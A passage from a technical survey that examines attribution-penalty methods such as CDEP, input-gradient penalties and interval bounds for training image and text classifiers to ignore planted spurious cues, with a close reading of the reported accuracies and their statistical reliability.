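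Erion and colleagues also object that every new type of layer needs its own decomposition rule, which might rule out networks with attention layers. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues have since supplied rules for attention in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024). As with the ReLU, they run the computation on β alone and assign the remainder to γ. They used the scores to find which parts of a trained language model perform a task, not as a training penalty.

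### Colour and shape in the same pixels

For ColorMNIST, Rieger and colleagues gave each digit class its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images. This is a test with a reversed cue. They trained a standard network with two convolutional layers thirty times per method and tried values of λ from 0.1 to 10,000. The average test accuracies, with Decoy MNIST for comparison, were:

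| | Unpenalized | RRR | Expected gradients | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 31.0% |
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 97.2% |

All three penalties worked on the grey squares, and Friedrich and colleagues got a similar 97.1% with CDEP in their own run. The methods performed differently on the coloured digits. Masking the digit would train the network to ignore its shape as well as its colour, while masking the black background would not discourage the network from using the colour.

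Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the images to greyscale would solve the problem, but they kept the colours to see whether a penalty could change what the network uses. They reasoned that a single pixel has a colour but no shape, because shape depends on how pixels are arranged. They therefore set the target contribution of individual pixels to zero, so that only combinations of pixels could affect the answer. Penalizing every pixel would require a separate decomposition for each one, so for every batch they sampled pixels from the places where digits usually have ink.

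A small example shows how pixels can count together while each counts for nothing alone. Let $p$ and $q$ be the brightness of two pixels, and let a network compute

$$f(p,q) = \text{ReLU}(p+q) - \text{ReLU}(p-q) - \text{ReLU}(q-p)$$

For brightnesses between 0 and 1, this output is twice the smaller of the two values. With $p=0.8$ and $q=1$, it is 1.6. For $p$ alone, the three units contribute 0.8, 0.8 and 0, so β is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0 = 0. β is also 0 for $q$ alone, but it is 1.6 for the pair. A penalty on single-pixel contributions therefore doesn't change this network. But the gradient with respect to $p$ is 2, so a penalty on input gradients would suppress the combination too. This may be why CDEP did better than RRR here.

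The same example shows a loophole. If $p$ and $q$ measure how red two neighbouring pixels are, the network detects a red area even though every single-pixel contribution is zero. Groups of pixels have colours as well as shapes, and the penalty does not favour the shapes. It removes the simplest way of using colour, which is to add up evidence pixel by pixel, but a network can find other ways. This may partly explain why the improvement stopped at 31%.

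### A constant answer scores 10%

Penalizing expected gradients raised accuracy from 0.2% to 10.0%, but Rieger and colleagues report that it reached this level only when the penalty was strong enough to make the network's prediction constant. A network that answers "3" to every image doesn't use colour, but it can't recognize digits either. It scores about 10% because about a tenth of the test images are 3s.

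A network can always satisfy an attribution penalty by giving the same output for every image, because then no input contributes anything. With ten classes, the cross-entropy is then about 2.3 per image, so a constant output can give a lower total loss once λ is large enough. Penalizing expected gradients on ColorMNIST makes this outcome nearly unavoidable, because the scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the network's output on an image and its average output on the training data. If the penalty drives every pixel's score to zero, every image must get the average output. Contextual decomposition doesn't have this problem with single pixels, because their contributions need not add up to the output, as the example with $p$ and $q$ shows.

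For this task, Erion and colleagues had suggested instead penalizing the variance between the attributions of the red, green and blue channels. Rieger and colleagues also tried this penalty, but the model trained with it did no better than chance.

The 10.0% accuracy also suggests that λ was chosen using images with reversed colours, which a user with only biased data would not have. A setting that gives a constant prediction looks best only on those images, where the alternative is 0.2%.

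A network can therefore gain the first ten points on a reversed-cue test by giving the same answer for every digit. Accuracy for each class exposes this, because a constant answer gives 100% for one digit and 0% for the other nine. Without those figures, identical scores on different test sets are a warning sign. In *Concept Distillation*, Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023) trained networks on digits with a telltale texture and tested them on four sets with different colours and textures. The unpenalized network scored 11.35% on all four, exactly the share of "1"s in the standard MNIST test set. The CDEP network scored 10.18% on all four, so it was probably giving a constant answer too.

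### How much of the colour is left at 31%

CDEP's 31.0% accuracy is well above what a constant answer would give, but far below the 97.7% that the standard PyTorch example network scored on ordinary MNIST in 2018 experiments by Singh and colleagues. Measured against that score, CDEP recovered a little under a third of the accuracy lost to colour.

The reversed test alone doesn't quite prove that the network used shape. A network that uses only colour gives one fixed answer for each of the ten inverted colours. If three of those answers happened to be right, it would score 30%. With random colours, such a network should score about 10%.

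Gupta and colleagues ran that test on networks trained on ColorMNIST:

| Test colours | Unpenalized | CDEP | Gupta and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 0.0% | 23.4% | 50.9% |
| Random | 16.6% | 37.4% | 46.6% |
| Random for each pixel | 15.9% | 33.1% | 38.9% |

The 37.4% shows that the CDEP network used shape, but it still used colour too, because otherwise the first two scores would be about equal. If both test sets recolour the same digits, the 14-point gap means changing the colours altered the answer on at least 14% of them. The share could be much higher, since a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy. The unpenalized network had learned a little about shape too, although its score on reversed colours was zero. The CDEP network's 23.4% on reversed colours is lower than the original 31.0%, so the result seems to depend on the training run or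 the settings.

The CDEP network's remaining reliance on colour probably explains only part of its errors. When every pixel had its own random colour, so that the digit had no overall colour, the network still scored only 33.1%. Some of these errors could arise because such speckled digits look unlike anything in the training data. But a network that had learned the shapes well and was only misled by colour would probably have scored higher.

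Gupta and colleagues' own method penalizes colour as a concept instead of penalizing pixels. With help from a larger pre-trained network, they find a direction in a hidden layer that separates colour patches from other images, and penalize the model if its gradient lines up with that direction. Accuracy on reversed colours was 41.8% with this method, and 50.9% when they added a penalty on explanations of individual images. With both penalties, reversed colours no longer lowered accuracy compared with random ones, but about half of the answers were wrong in both cases.

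*Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) reached 64.9% accuracy on reversed colours with a spatial map. A vision-language model located the digit in each image, and they reduced its map to a thin band around the digit's outline. For the first 11 of 30 epochs, they trained the network only to match its own heat map to this band, and then they added the classification loss. Pixels on the outline are as brightly coloured as the rest of the digit, so matching the band can't teach the network to ignore colour, but it does direct the network to where the shape is easiest to read. They tested only reversed colours, so their result doesn't separate errors due to colour from errors due to poorly learned shapes.

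## Random words, articles and gendered pronouns inserted in film reviews

A word is easier to mask than a colour because masking it doesn't change the rest of the sentence. Rieger and colleagues tried three ways of inserting words into the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which Hugging Face describes as 11,855 single sentences from film reviews. CDEP raised accuracy by 10 to 19 percentage points in each case.

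The three results don't all measure the same thing. In one variant, the test sentences almost certainly never contain the planted words, so a network could still respond strongly to those words without losing accuracy. In another, accuracy is measured only on test sentences that contain the cue, but there may be only a few dozen of them.

### Planting the words

These short sentences, made up for illustration, follow the three patterns:

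| Cue | Share of the data affected | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 100% | "a warm and text funny film" | "a dull video and lazy film" |
| Articles | 27% | "a cast is superb" | "the plot is thin" |
| Pronouns | about 2% | "she is superb as Hamlet" | "he looks bored throughout" |

Rieger and colleagues chose "text" and "video" as the random words, which did not otherwise occur in the data but had entries in Word2Vec, a ready-made table of word vectors.

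For the other two variants, they took sentences that already contained an article or a pronoun and replaced that word where necessary, without inserting any extra words. "A" and "she" then appeared only in positive sentences, and "the" and "he" only in negative ones. This mostly preserves the grammar, although one of their examples refers to Al Pacino as "she".

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes planted cues by their coverage, the share of examples that contain the cue, and their productivity, the largest share of those examples that have the same label. All the planted words have perfect productivity, but their coverage differs. A network can classify every training sentence by looking only for "text" and "video", but "she" and "he" are missing from 98% of the data, so a network trained with those cues has to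 learn sentiment as well.

The classifier was an LSTM with two layers of 128 hidden units, followed by a fully connected layer. For CDEP, a rule found the planted words and set the target for their contribution to zero. The accuracies were:

| Cue | Unpenalized | CDEP | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 56.6 ± 5.8% | 75.4 ± 0.9% | 18.8 |
| Articles | 57.8 ± 0.8% | 68.2 ± 0.8% | 10.4 |
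| Pronouns (only test sentences with pronouns) | 64.2 ± 3.1% | 78.0 ± 3.0% | 13.8 |

The ± figures are presumably standard deviations over training runs, since Rieger and colleagues report averages over several runs for their other tasks. They don't give the number of runs for the text experiments.

The gains for random words and articles are too large to be due to the chance selection of test sentences. The binary version of SST has 1,821 test sentences, according to PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.datasets.sst2*, so an accuracy of 75.4% has a sampling error of about one point.

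The unpenalized network's accuracy of 56.6% on the random words is not far above guessing, and its spread is by far the largest in the table. My best explanation is that such a network has learned to rely on two words, so when neither is present, its answers depend on chance differences between training runs.

 

### Do the test sentences contain the cue?

Rieger and colleagues write that they injected the cues into the training set and tested on an "unbiased" test set. Neither their paper nor the README of their public code, *deep explanation penalization*, describes how they built the test files for text, so readers have to infer this from other details.

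For the random words, it is fairly safe to infer that the cue is absent from an unmodified test set, because the original data contained neither "text" nor "video".

The pronoun test is different because it counts only sentences with pronouns. If those sentences are unmodified, "he" and "she" are only as weakly linked to sentiment as they are in ordinary reviews, so the cue is roughly random. Relying on it can lower accuracy here, since a network that treats "he" as a sign of a bad review will misclassify some favourable reviews of actors.

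The articles are harder to work out. Only 27% of the data had a biased article, so the network could learn sentiment from the other 73%. Suppose it classifies 80% of article-free test sentences correctly and does no better than guessing on the rest. If 27% of the test sentences contain an article, its overall accuracy should be

$$0.73 \times 80\% + 0.27 \times 50\% \approx 72\%$$

The unpenalized network scored only 57.8%. The accuracy may cover only sentences with articles, the test may have reversed the cue, or the network may have learned little from the article-free sentences. But the score would also make sense if about three quarters of the test sentences contained an article, which is plausible for full English sentences.

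Rieger and colleagues don't specify whether they trained on the standard binary training file. If they did, their training data probably included many fragments. The file has 67,349 entries, more than five times the number of sentences in the whole treebank, and Hugging Face's preview includes entries such as "funny yet".

### The choice of λ

Rieger and colleagues tried the same wide range of λ for text as for digits. They used a fixed λ, though they expect that making it proportional to the ordinary loss could make training more stable. For Decoy MNIST, they chose the λ that performed best on validation data. They don't state in the paper or the README how they chose it for text, or whether the validation sentences contained the planted words.

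Gains from a λ chosen on biased sentences would be more impressive than gains from one chosen on clean sentences. If λ was chosen on the test sentences themselves, the reported accuracies are somewhat too high. The overestimate would be small with 1,821 test sentences but not with 36, where getting two more sentences right raises accuracy by 5.6 points.

### Learning sentiment while still using the word

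The test sentences don't contain "text" or "video", so accuracy depends on how well the network classifies sentiment from other words. The 18.8-point gain is good evidence that CDEP made the network learn more about sentiment, but only indirect evidence that the network uses the planted words less.

The two are connected through the training gradient. Suppose the word "text" alone adds 6 to the score of a positive review. The predicted probability is then 0.998, and the gap to the correct label, which drives further learning, is only 0.0025. If the penalty limits the word's contribution to 1, the probability is 0.73 and the gap is 0.27, about a hundred times larger. Training then pushes the network much harder to learn sentiment, although the network still uses the word.

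After training, such a network could classify every clean test sentence correctly and still classify a mildly negative review as positive if it contains "text", because the word would raise the score from −0.5 to +0.5. Accuracy can therefore recover fully even when the network relies on the word only somewhat less than before.

The inserted word can also affect the prediction by changing how the network weighs other words. In an LSTM, contextual decomposition excludes any product of the word and its context from the word's own score. A network could therefore learn to give more weight to the favourable words in a sentence when "text" is present, and a penalty on "text" alone would not directly discourage this. The clean test would not reveal it either, because "text" is not inserted there.

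Rieger and colleagues don't report a flip rate, which would measure use of the word directly.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) does put the cue in the test data, by adding special tokens that determine the label to both training and test sentences. A model trained with these tokens scored 100% on the test sentences, while a similar model trained only on the original data did no better than chance, so the first model must have used the tokens. Some of the cues depend on context. For example, a token determines the label only if another special token is present, or the order of two tokens determines it. Such cues would be a harder test for a penalty on single words than "text" and "video" are.

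*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) plants words such as "country" and "city" in Yelp reviews so that they correlate with the ratings, and compares accuracy on a normal test set and an "anti" test set. It also applies SHAP, an attribution method, to 100 test reviews that contain the planted words. These words shifted the predictions of BERT, a transformer language model, towards the ratings they had accompanied in training.

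### How many sentences have pronouns?

The pronoun result comes closest to measuring reliance, because every counted sentence contains the cue. It is also the least certain of the three. If 2% of the 1,821 test sentences qualify, the accuracy rests on about 36 sentences. The standard error of an accuracy of 78% on 36 sentences is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{36}} \approx 0.069$$

or about 7 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 62% to 88%. At 64.2%, the unpenalized network's accuracy, the error is about 8 points.

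The reported spread of ±3.0 measures only how much the accuracy changes when one retrains the network and tests it on the same 36 sentences. If those sentences happen to be easy, the accuracy will be too high in every run. Averaging over a very large number of runs would remove the variation due to training, but an error of at least 6 points from the choice of sentences would probably remain.

The comparison between the two networks is a little more secure than either accuracy, because both were tested on the same sentences, but 13.8 points on 36 sentences is only five more correct answers. If CDEP corrected five answers and spoiled none, all five changes would go the same way by chance one time in 16, assuming each was equally likely to help or hurt. If it corrected eight and spoiled three, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. These figures are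 for one network of each kind, and averages over several runs would be somewhat steadier.

The count of 36 may be too low, however. Rieger and colleagues give the 2% as a share of the training data in one place and of the whole data set in another, and they don't report the number of test sentences. If the training data consisted largely of fragments, pronouns would be more common in the full test sentences. If 5% of the test sentences contained them, there would be 91 such sentences and an error of 4.3 points. At 8%, there would be 146 and an error of 3.4 points. With that many sentences, the gain would be fairly convincing.

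Rieger and colleagues also report that accuracy on sentences without pronouns did not change. That fits the low coverage of this cue, since the network could learn sentiment from the other 98% of the data with or without the penalty. It also makes the 13.8-point gain easier to interpret than the 18.8-point gain for random words. If the network's ability to classify sentiment stayed the same, the gain on pronoun sentences most likely came from using the pronouns less.

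### An LSTM trained on clean text

The table has no row for the same LSTM trained on the original sentences, so it's unclear how much accuracy CDEP could have recovered. If that LSTM reaches only 77% on the original sentences, then 75.4% is nearly a full recovery, but if it reaches 87%, a large loss remains. Idahl and colleagues also recommend this comparison because a model has verifiably learned a planted cue only if it does substantially worse on the original data than a model trained on that data.

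The best available substitute comes from Murdoch and colleagues, who trained an LSTM on the binary version of SST and got 87.2%. Relative to that figure, CDEP recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost to the random words and about 35% of that lost to the articles. It still did worse than a logistic regression that ignores word order, which got 83.2%.

These percentages are rough. Murdoch and colleagues used an LSTM of a different size, with 168 hidden units, and may have trained it on different parts of the treebank. But a gap of 12 points is large enough to need an explanation. The planted words may still have taken up part of the training signal, or a strong penalty may have interfered with learning sentiment. Training the same LSTM on clean text, with and without a penalty on some harmless word, would help separate these explanations.

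### Deleting or swapping the words

Deleting "text" and "video" from the biased training sentences restores the original sentences, so for the random words the two missing baselines, deleting the words and training on clean text, are the same experiment. CDEP seems unlikely to do much better than that baseline. The random-word experiment is useful for studying whether a penalty works, but it gives no reason to prefer the penalty to deleting the words.

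One could delete both articles or replace both with "the". This loses the original choice of article, but that choice seldom affects whether a review is favourable.

Swapping the pronouns is probably better than deleting them. Swapping means adding a copy of each affected training sentence with the other pronoun and the same label, so that "she is superb as Hamlet" and "he is superb as Hamlet" are both positive. The choice of pronoun then carries no information about the label, and both words also stay in the training data, which they wouldn't after deletion. About 2% of the sentences contain a pronoun, so the copies would enlarge the training set by only about 2%. A careful swap also has to change "his" and "her" to match. It can leave a name with the wrong pronoun, but the biased data already have that problem.

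A penalty could have an advantage over hiding a word when the word is both a cue and part of the meaning. *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (2022) compares the two approaches. After each pass through the training data, its method identifies words that seem specific to that data set. One version hides these words during the next pass. Another keeps them but penalizes their squared attributions, because hiding them might remove substantial information, which is not a risk with "text" and "video".

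Rieger and colleagues included a comparison of this kind in an experiment on predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Hiding the defendants' race reduced the rate at which the network wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk only from 47% to 44%, while the rate for white defendants rose from 22% to 23%. The researchers explain that other columns in the data, such as age, also differ between the groups. CDEP lowered the two rates to 39% and 20%, but here they used it to increase the importance of race, so that the network could account for those differences. Deletion should work better in the film reviews, where the planted words are the only features that the experimenters tied to the label.

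Swapping is also possible after training. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) edits the cue in a test input and combines the model's predictions for the different versions. This requires no labelled training data, and some variants of the method don't need access to the model's weights, but the user has to know the cue and its possible values.

For pronouns, one would run the model on the "he" and "she" versions of each sentence and average the two probabilities. If the edits are exact, the average is the same whichever pronoun the sentence started with, so the flip rate is zero. But averaging doesn't teach the model anything about sentiment. If a model has learned only that "text" means positive and "video" means negative, averaging over the two versions would stop its predictions from depending on the choice of word but leave its accuracy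 at about 50%, whereas the network above still used "text" but classified every clean sentence correctly.

### Other penalties and transformers

Rieger and colleagues tested other penalties on digits but not on text, so the text results don't show whether contextual decomposition matters or whether any penalty on the planted words would work as well. Results on images suggest that the choice of penalty can matter, and that CDEP isn't always the better one. CDEP did better than the other penalties on coloured digits, but when Friedrich and colleagues put misleading squares on small images of clothing, RRR reached 89.4% accuracy, about the same as training without the squares, and CDEP reached only 76.7%.

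The nearest comparison on text comes from *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, which fine-tuned BERT on Decoy IMDB, a set of film reviews with a planted cue modelled on Decoy MNIST. CDEP was not among the methods:

| Penalty | Average accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 ± 0.0% | 0.1 ± 0.0% |
| Input gradients (RRR) | 71.4 ± 2.3% | 64.7 ± 19.7% |
| Smoothed input gradients | 74.0 ± 3.8% | 68.6 ± 25.3% |
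| Largest gradient found by random changes to the cue | 78.2 ± 3.6% | 74.0 ± 5.4% |
| Largest gradient found by a directed search | 86.8 ± 2.7% | 83.0 ± 12.3% |

An attribution penalty can make a large difference to a transformer trained on biased reviews, and results differ by up to 15 points between types of penalty. Worst-group accuracy varies widely between training runs, so a single run could turn out much better or worse than the average.

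If the groups are the two classes, BERT's average accuracy of 50.0% and minimum of 0.1% without the penalty mean that it gave almost every review the same label. The unpenalized LSTM's 56.6% accuracy on the random words could have a similar cause, but Rieger and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

Idahl and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the "text" and "video" sentences to study explanations, but didn't test a penalty. They object that the inserted words break the grammar and that people would easily spot them after reading a few sentences. To create a more natural cue, they removed every negative sentence containing "movie" from the training data and left the remaining sentences unchanged. Accuracy on test sentences containing "movie" fell to 47.5%, although the cue affected less than 3.3% of the data. Pre-training on large amounts of text evidently did not keep BERT from relying on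 a rare cue. The "movie" cue would also test CDEP better than "text" and "video", because it is an ordinary word that occurs in the test sentences.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names in film reviews as cues and studied how language models process them. They found that particular attention heads, the components that pass information between words, focus on the names and push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. Switching off these heads reduced the effect of the cue without the need for a penalty during training.

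At least one team has tried to reproduce the CDEP experiments. Its three members rewrote the code in another software framework for a reproducibility challenge in spring 2021, according to DagsHub's *Wrapping up the Papers with Code ML Reproducibility Challenge*. Their repository, *Re CDEP*, has scripts for all three kinds of biased sentences, but neither its README nor DagsHub's article includes accuracies for text. The original code's README doesn't include them either, and its figures for coloured digits, a rise from 0.5% to 25.1%, differ from the published 0.2% and 31.0%. Nobody appears to have published results for CDEP on these three data sets with a transformer.

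## Flat at the training points but still using the cue

The grey squares and the inserted words are both cues that take only a few separate values. A square beside a training digit has one of ten shades, and a biased review contains either "text" or "video". The input-gradient penalty measures the slope of the output only at those values. A network's output can therefore be flat at every one of them and still be different for each.

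### A staircase

The function

$$f(x) = x - \frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{2\pi}$$

does exactly this. Its slope is $1-\cos(2\pi x)$, which is zero at every whole number, but the sine is zero there too, so $f(x)=x$. Between 3 and 4 it looks like this:

| $x$ | 3 | 3.1 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | 3 | 3.006 | 3.09 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Slope | 0 | 0.19 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For Decoy MNIST, let $x = (255-\text{shade})/25$, which is 0 for the white square beside a "0" and 9 for the dark square beside a "9". A network that computes $f(x)$ from the square and gives the result as its answer is right on every training image, and its gradient penalty is zero however large λ is. Gradient maps of test images would also show no gradient at the square, as long as the test squares have the same ten shades.

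A model can be flat at the training points and still use the cue even when the cue takes only two values. Let $x=0$ stand for the vector of the word "video", $x=1$ for that of "text", and the values in between for points on the line between them. No review contains a word from the middle of that line, so the output can rise arbitrarily steeply there without adding to the penalty.

A network that used only a staircase response to shade would score 10% on digits with random shades. Ross and colleagues measured 96%, which rules out such a network in their experiment. A test on reviews that contain neither "text" nor "video" wouldn't rule out a staircase response to those words.

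Integrated gradients would register this cue. From a baseline of 0 to an input of 3, the score is

$$3\int_0^1 \big(1-\cos(6\pi\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha = 3$$

which is the full rise in the output, because the path crosses the steep parts. A baseline that already has the cue at 3 would give a score of zero.

The gradient is correct at $x=3$, where a tiny change in the shade has no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input, whereas integrated gradients and SHAP may not be. Ross calls input gradients "first-order" explanations, meaning linear approximations of the model around one input. The problem comes from using these gradients to control how the model responds when the cue jumps from one level to another.

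### Local and global insensitivity

Limiting how fast the slope can change also limits how much the output can change between two flat points. Suppose the slope can change by at most $M$ per unit of $x$ and is zero at two levels one unit apart. The slope can then reach at most $M/2$ halfway between them, so the output can rise by at most $M/4$. A full step of 1 needs $M$ to be at least 4. If $M$ is kept to 0.4, the step can't exceed 0.1, so being flat at the training points does imply near-insensitivity in between. But a general limit on $M$ also applies to the core features, where the network may need sharp changes to tell a "3" from an "8".

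Heo and colleagues make a similar argument with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose "length scale" sets how far an input must move before the output can change much. Their model predicts a number from two features, and the second is the cue. They fit it to the training labels with the extra condition that the slope with respect to the cue is zero at every training point. They then derive

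$$f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1,x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

where δ is the change in the cue and Θ hides constant factors. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ is the average of $1/\text{(length scale)}^2$ under their prior, so a small ratio means very smooth functions. They conclude that the gradient condition gives global insensitivity only if the functions are strongly smooth to begin with.

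The theorem is narrower than that conclusion. It assumes the same prior on smoothness for both features. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that separate priors would remove the problem, but they see no practical way to set smoothness for each feature in a deep network. The proof also assumes that δ is much smaller than the distance to any training point, whereas switching the cue moves the input far from a training point. The inequality can't hold for every data set, since multiplying all labels by −1 turns $f$ into $-f$ and reverses the sign of the difference. The theorem is better evidence for how the cue's effect scales with smoothness than for any minimum effect.

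They also analyse a two-layer ReLU network whose masked gradients are exactly zero on the training data. Its output can still change when the cue does, by an amount that grows with the size of the change and with the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay, the third term in the 2017 loss, limits that sum, so on this account the gradient penalty depends on weight decay to limit the cue's effect.

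Heo and colleagues trained a three-layer network on points in a plane, where only the horizontal position should matter. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary was nearly vertical beside every training point but curved in between. Adding strong weight decay straightened it.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* tests the gradient penalty on a version of Decoy MNIST with corner patches. Accuracy fell quickly when weight decay moved away from its tuned value, but hardly varied with the share of training images that had masks. The paper suggests that weight decay may account for most of the improvement in earlier methods, or is at least indispensable to them. Its unpenalized baseline used no weight decay, so the rise in average accuracy from 63.9% to 92.2% with the gradient penalty probably reflects both the penalty and weight decay.

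Normalizing the penalty, as Younesian and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem. On a staircase function, the gradient with respect to the cue is still zero at each training point, so the cue's share of the total is also zero.

### Training on altered cues

Heo and colleagues' alternative is to change the masked features during training and require the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon\odot m_n), y_n\big)$$

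The mask $m_n$ confines the change ε to the cue, κ limits how much any masked feature can change, and α is now just a weight. Finding the true maximum is too hard for a deep network, so the paper tries three substitutes.

- *Random noise* replaces the maximum with an average over random changes to the masked region.
- *Worst-case search* starts from the training image and takes seven steps, each of which moves the masked pixels in the direction that increases the loss. It may miss the worst change.
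- *Interval bounds* pass the whole range of allowed inputs through the network, layer by layer, to get a guaranteed range for each class score. The loss then combines the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible scores of the others. These extremes may never occur together, so the bound is pessimistic, and Heo and colleagues recommend it only for small networks.

On the staircase, how strongly training discourages the cue depends on κ. From $x=3$, a change of 0.1 moves the output by only 0.006, so training with κ = 0.1 would barely discourage it. With κ = 1, the changes reach the neighbouring levels, where the network would output "2" or "4" and incur a large loss.

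A second theorem bounds the remaining effect of the cue by $2C(\alpha/\beta)\,\delta_{max}f_{max}$, where α and β again describe smoothness. $C$ is the largest distance, along the cue's axis, from any possible input to one on which the trained model has a small loss. If training succeeds at every value of the cue, $C$ is zero and no smoothing is necessary. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will succeed.

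*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* instead penalizes the largest masked gradient anywhere in a region around each training point. If the slope stays below $\delta$ throughout a region of radius $\epsilon$, moving the cue within it changes the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. The staircase does not meet this condition because its slope reaches 2 halfway between levels.

Words have no such halfway points, so for film reviews the method replaces the planted word with others from a list of known spurious words and finds the largest gradient among them. This directed search gave the best results on Decoy IMDB. The test set is fairly demanding because every test review contains either "spielberg" or "jonah" at random, and these words marked positive and negative reviews, respectively, in training. But a function that is flat at both words also avoids this penalty, even if its outputs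 for them differ. Comparing the two outputs directly would detect that difference.

### Many irrelevant pixels

Random noise works poorly when the cue occupies many features at once. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that predicts $y$ from $D+1$ inputs. The first $D$ are the cue, and each equals $y$ exactly. The last is the core feature, which equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. After training with independent noise of variance 1 on each masked input, the weights are

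$$w_{cue} = \frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{ for each cue input},\qquad w_{core} = \frac{K}{D+K}$$

Each masked input has become a measurement of $y$ with variance 1, and the best way to combine measurements is to weight each by one over its variance. One noisy copy adds little information, but the noise averages out over many. With $K=10$, a single cue input gets 9% of the total weight, and ten together get half. If the cue fills half of a 28-by-28-pixel image, $D$ is 392 and the cue gets 97.5% of the weight.

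The result depends on the noise being independent from pixel to pixel. If one random number shifted all the masked inputs together, the copies would give no more information than a single measurement, and their combined weight would be $1/(1+K)$ for any $D$. Recolouring a whole patch at once shifts the inputs together in this way. A worst-case search can also push all the pixels in the same direction, so averaging wouldn't weaken it in a linear model. In a deep network, the difficulty is finding the worst change.

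### Decoy and digit side by side

Heo and colleagues found every method about equally good on the original Decoy MNIST, so they built a harder one. Each image puts a digit next to a decoy area whose colour gives away the label. The decoy fills half of the image, and the two halves swap places at random. In the validation and test images, the decoy has the colour of a random other digit, so a network that uses only the decoy should score close to zero. The network had three fully connected layers, and the figures are averages over three runs:

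| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| CDEP | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Random noise | 29.5% | 19.5% |
| Worst-case search | 67.6% | 51.4% |
| Interval bounds | 68.1% | 47.6% |
| Worst-case search + gradient penalty | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| Interval bounds + gradient penalty | 96.9% | 95.0% |

The combined result is strong evidence that the network relies little on the decoy, at least for the colours tested. Nearly every test image has a decoy that points to a wrong digit, and the network still classifies 96.9% of them correctly.

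To see why the combination helps so much, Heo and colleagues measured the gradients on training images. The median size of the gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with interval bounds, almost 3,000 times as large, yet the two networks had similar accuracy. As a fraction of the gradient on the digit, the gradient on the decoy was larger with the gradient penalty (0.26) than with interval bounds (0.05). Apparently, the gradient penalty had flattened the response to both the digit and the decoy, while interval bounds had kept the response to the digit but not fully suppressed the response to the decoy. Judging the two networks by the attribution to the cue alone would therefore have been very misleading.

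The search radius κ mattered roughly as the staircase suggests. Worst-case search without the gradient penalty scored 16.5% with κ = 0.0001 and 19.1% with κ = 0.1, hardly better than no penalty, but 62.5% with κ = 1 and 74.6% with κ = 2. Raising λ did not improve the gradient penalty in the same way, as accuracy fell from 64.1% at λ = 10 to between 48% and 50% at every value tested from 20 to 1,000. None of these gradient-penalty runs reached the 72.5% in the table, possibly because Heo and colleagues also tuned weight decay for the main result.

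The errors at 72.5% accuracy could come from using the decoy or from learning the digits badly, and a test with the decoy blanked out would have helped to separate the two. All the methods also benefited from being tuned on validation images with misleading decoys, which favored settings that made the model ignore the decoy.

Although integrated gradients detect a staircase, penalizing them did much worse here than the plain gradient penalty, reaching only 26.7%, or 80.5% when combined with worst-case search. Heo and colleagues don't explain the low score. Evidently, an attribution method can detect a cue in a trained network without being a good training signal.

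### CDEP at 97% and at 14.5%

Rieger and colleagues got 97.2% accuracy with CDEP on Decoy MNIST, while Heo and colleagues got 14.5% on a different version of the dataset, slightly less than without a penalty. The cue in the original is a square of 16 pixels, out of 784, and is always in a corner. In the new version, it fills half of the image and can be on either side. Heo and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the much larger volume of spurious features.

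They also point out that they didn't use a pretrained network, whereas Rieger and colleagues did for their skin-cancer classifier. This explanation is less convincing for the digits, where Rieger and colleagues used a small convolutional network.

The tuning may have contributed. Heo and colleagues tried four values of λ for both penalties, but they tried different values of weight decay, also four, only for the gradient penalty. They gave CDEP the value that suited the unpenalized network. If penalties on local explanations need strong smoothing, as they argue, this put CDEP at a disadvantage. CDEP still helped in their code when added to worst-case search, raising accuracy from 67.6% to 84.8%.

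The 14.5% result suggests that success on small squares may not carry over to a large cue, but it is weak evidence that CDEP is worse than the gradient penalty in general.

### Leaves, photographs and clothing

Heo and colleagues also tested skin-lesion images and two other sets of real photographs, one of them showing plant leaves that the network has to label healthy or diseased. Networks tend to use the nutrient solution behind the leaf, so the mask covers the background, and the test images have an average colour in place of the background. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8% without a penalty, 68.2% with the gradient penalty, 78.5% with worst-case search and 80.1% with interval bounds plus the gradient penalty. CDEP scored 54.2%, but with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs.

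They then added noise of increasing strength to the background:

| Average accuracy | Weak noise | Medium noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 59.8% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 71.6% | 68.7% | 56.1% |
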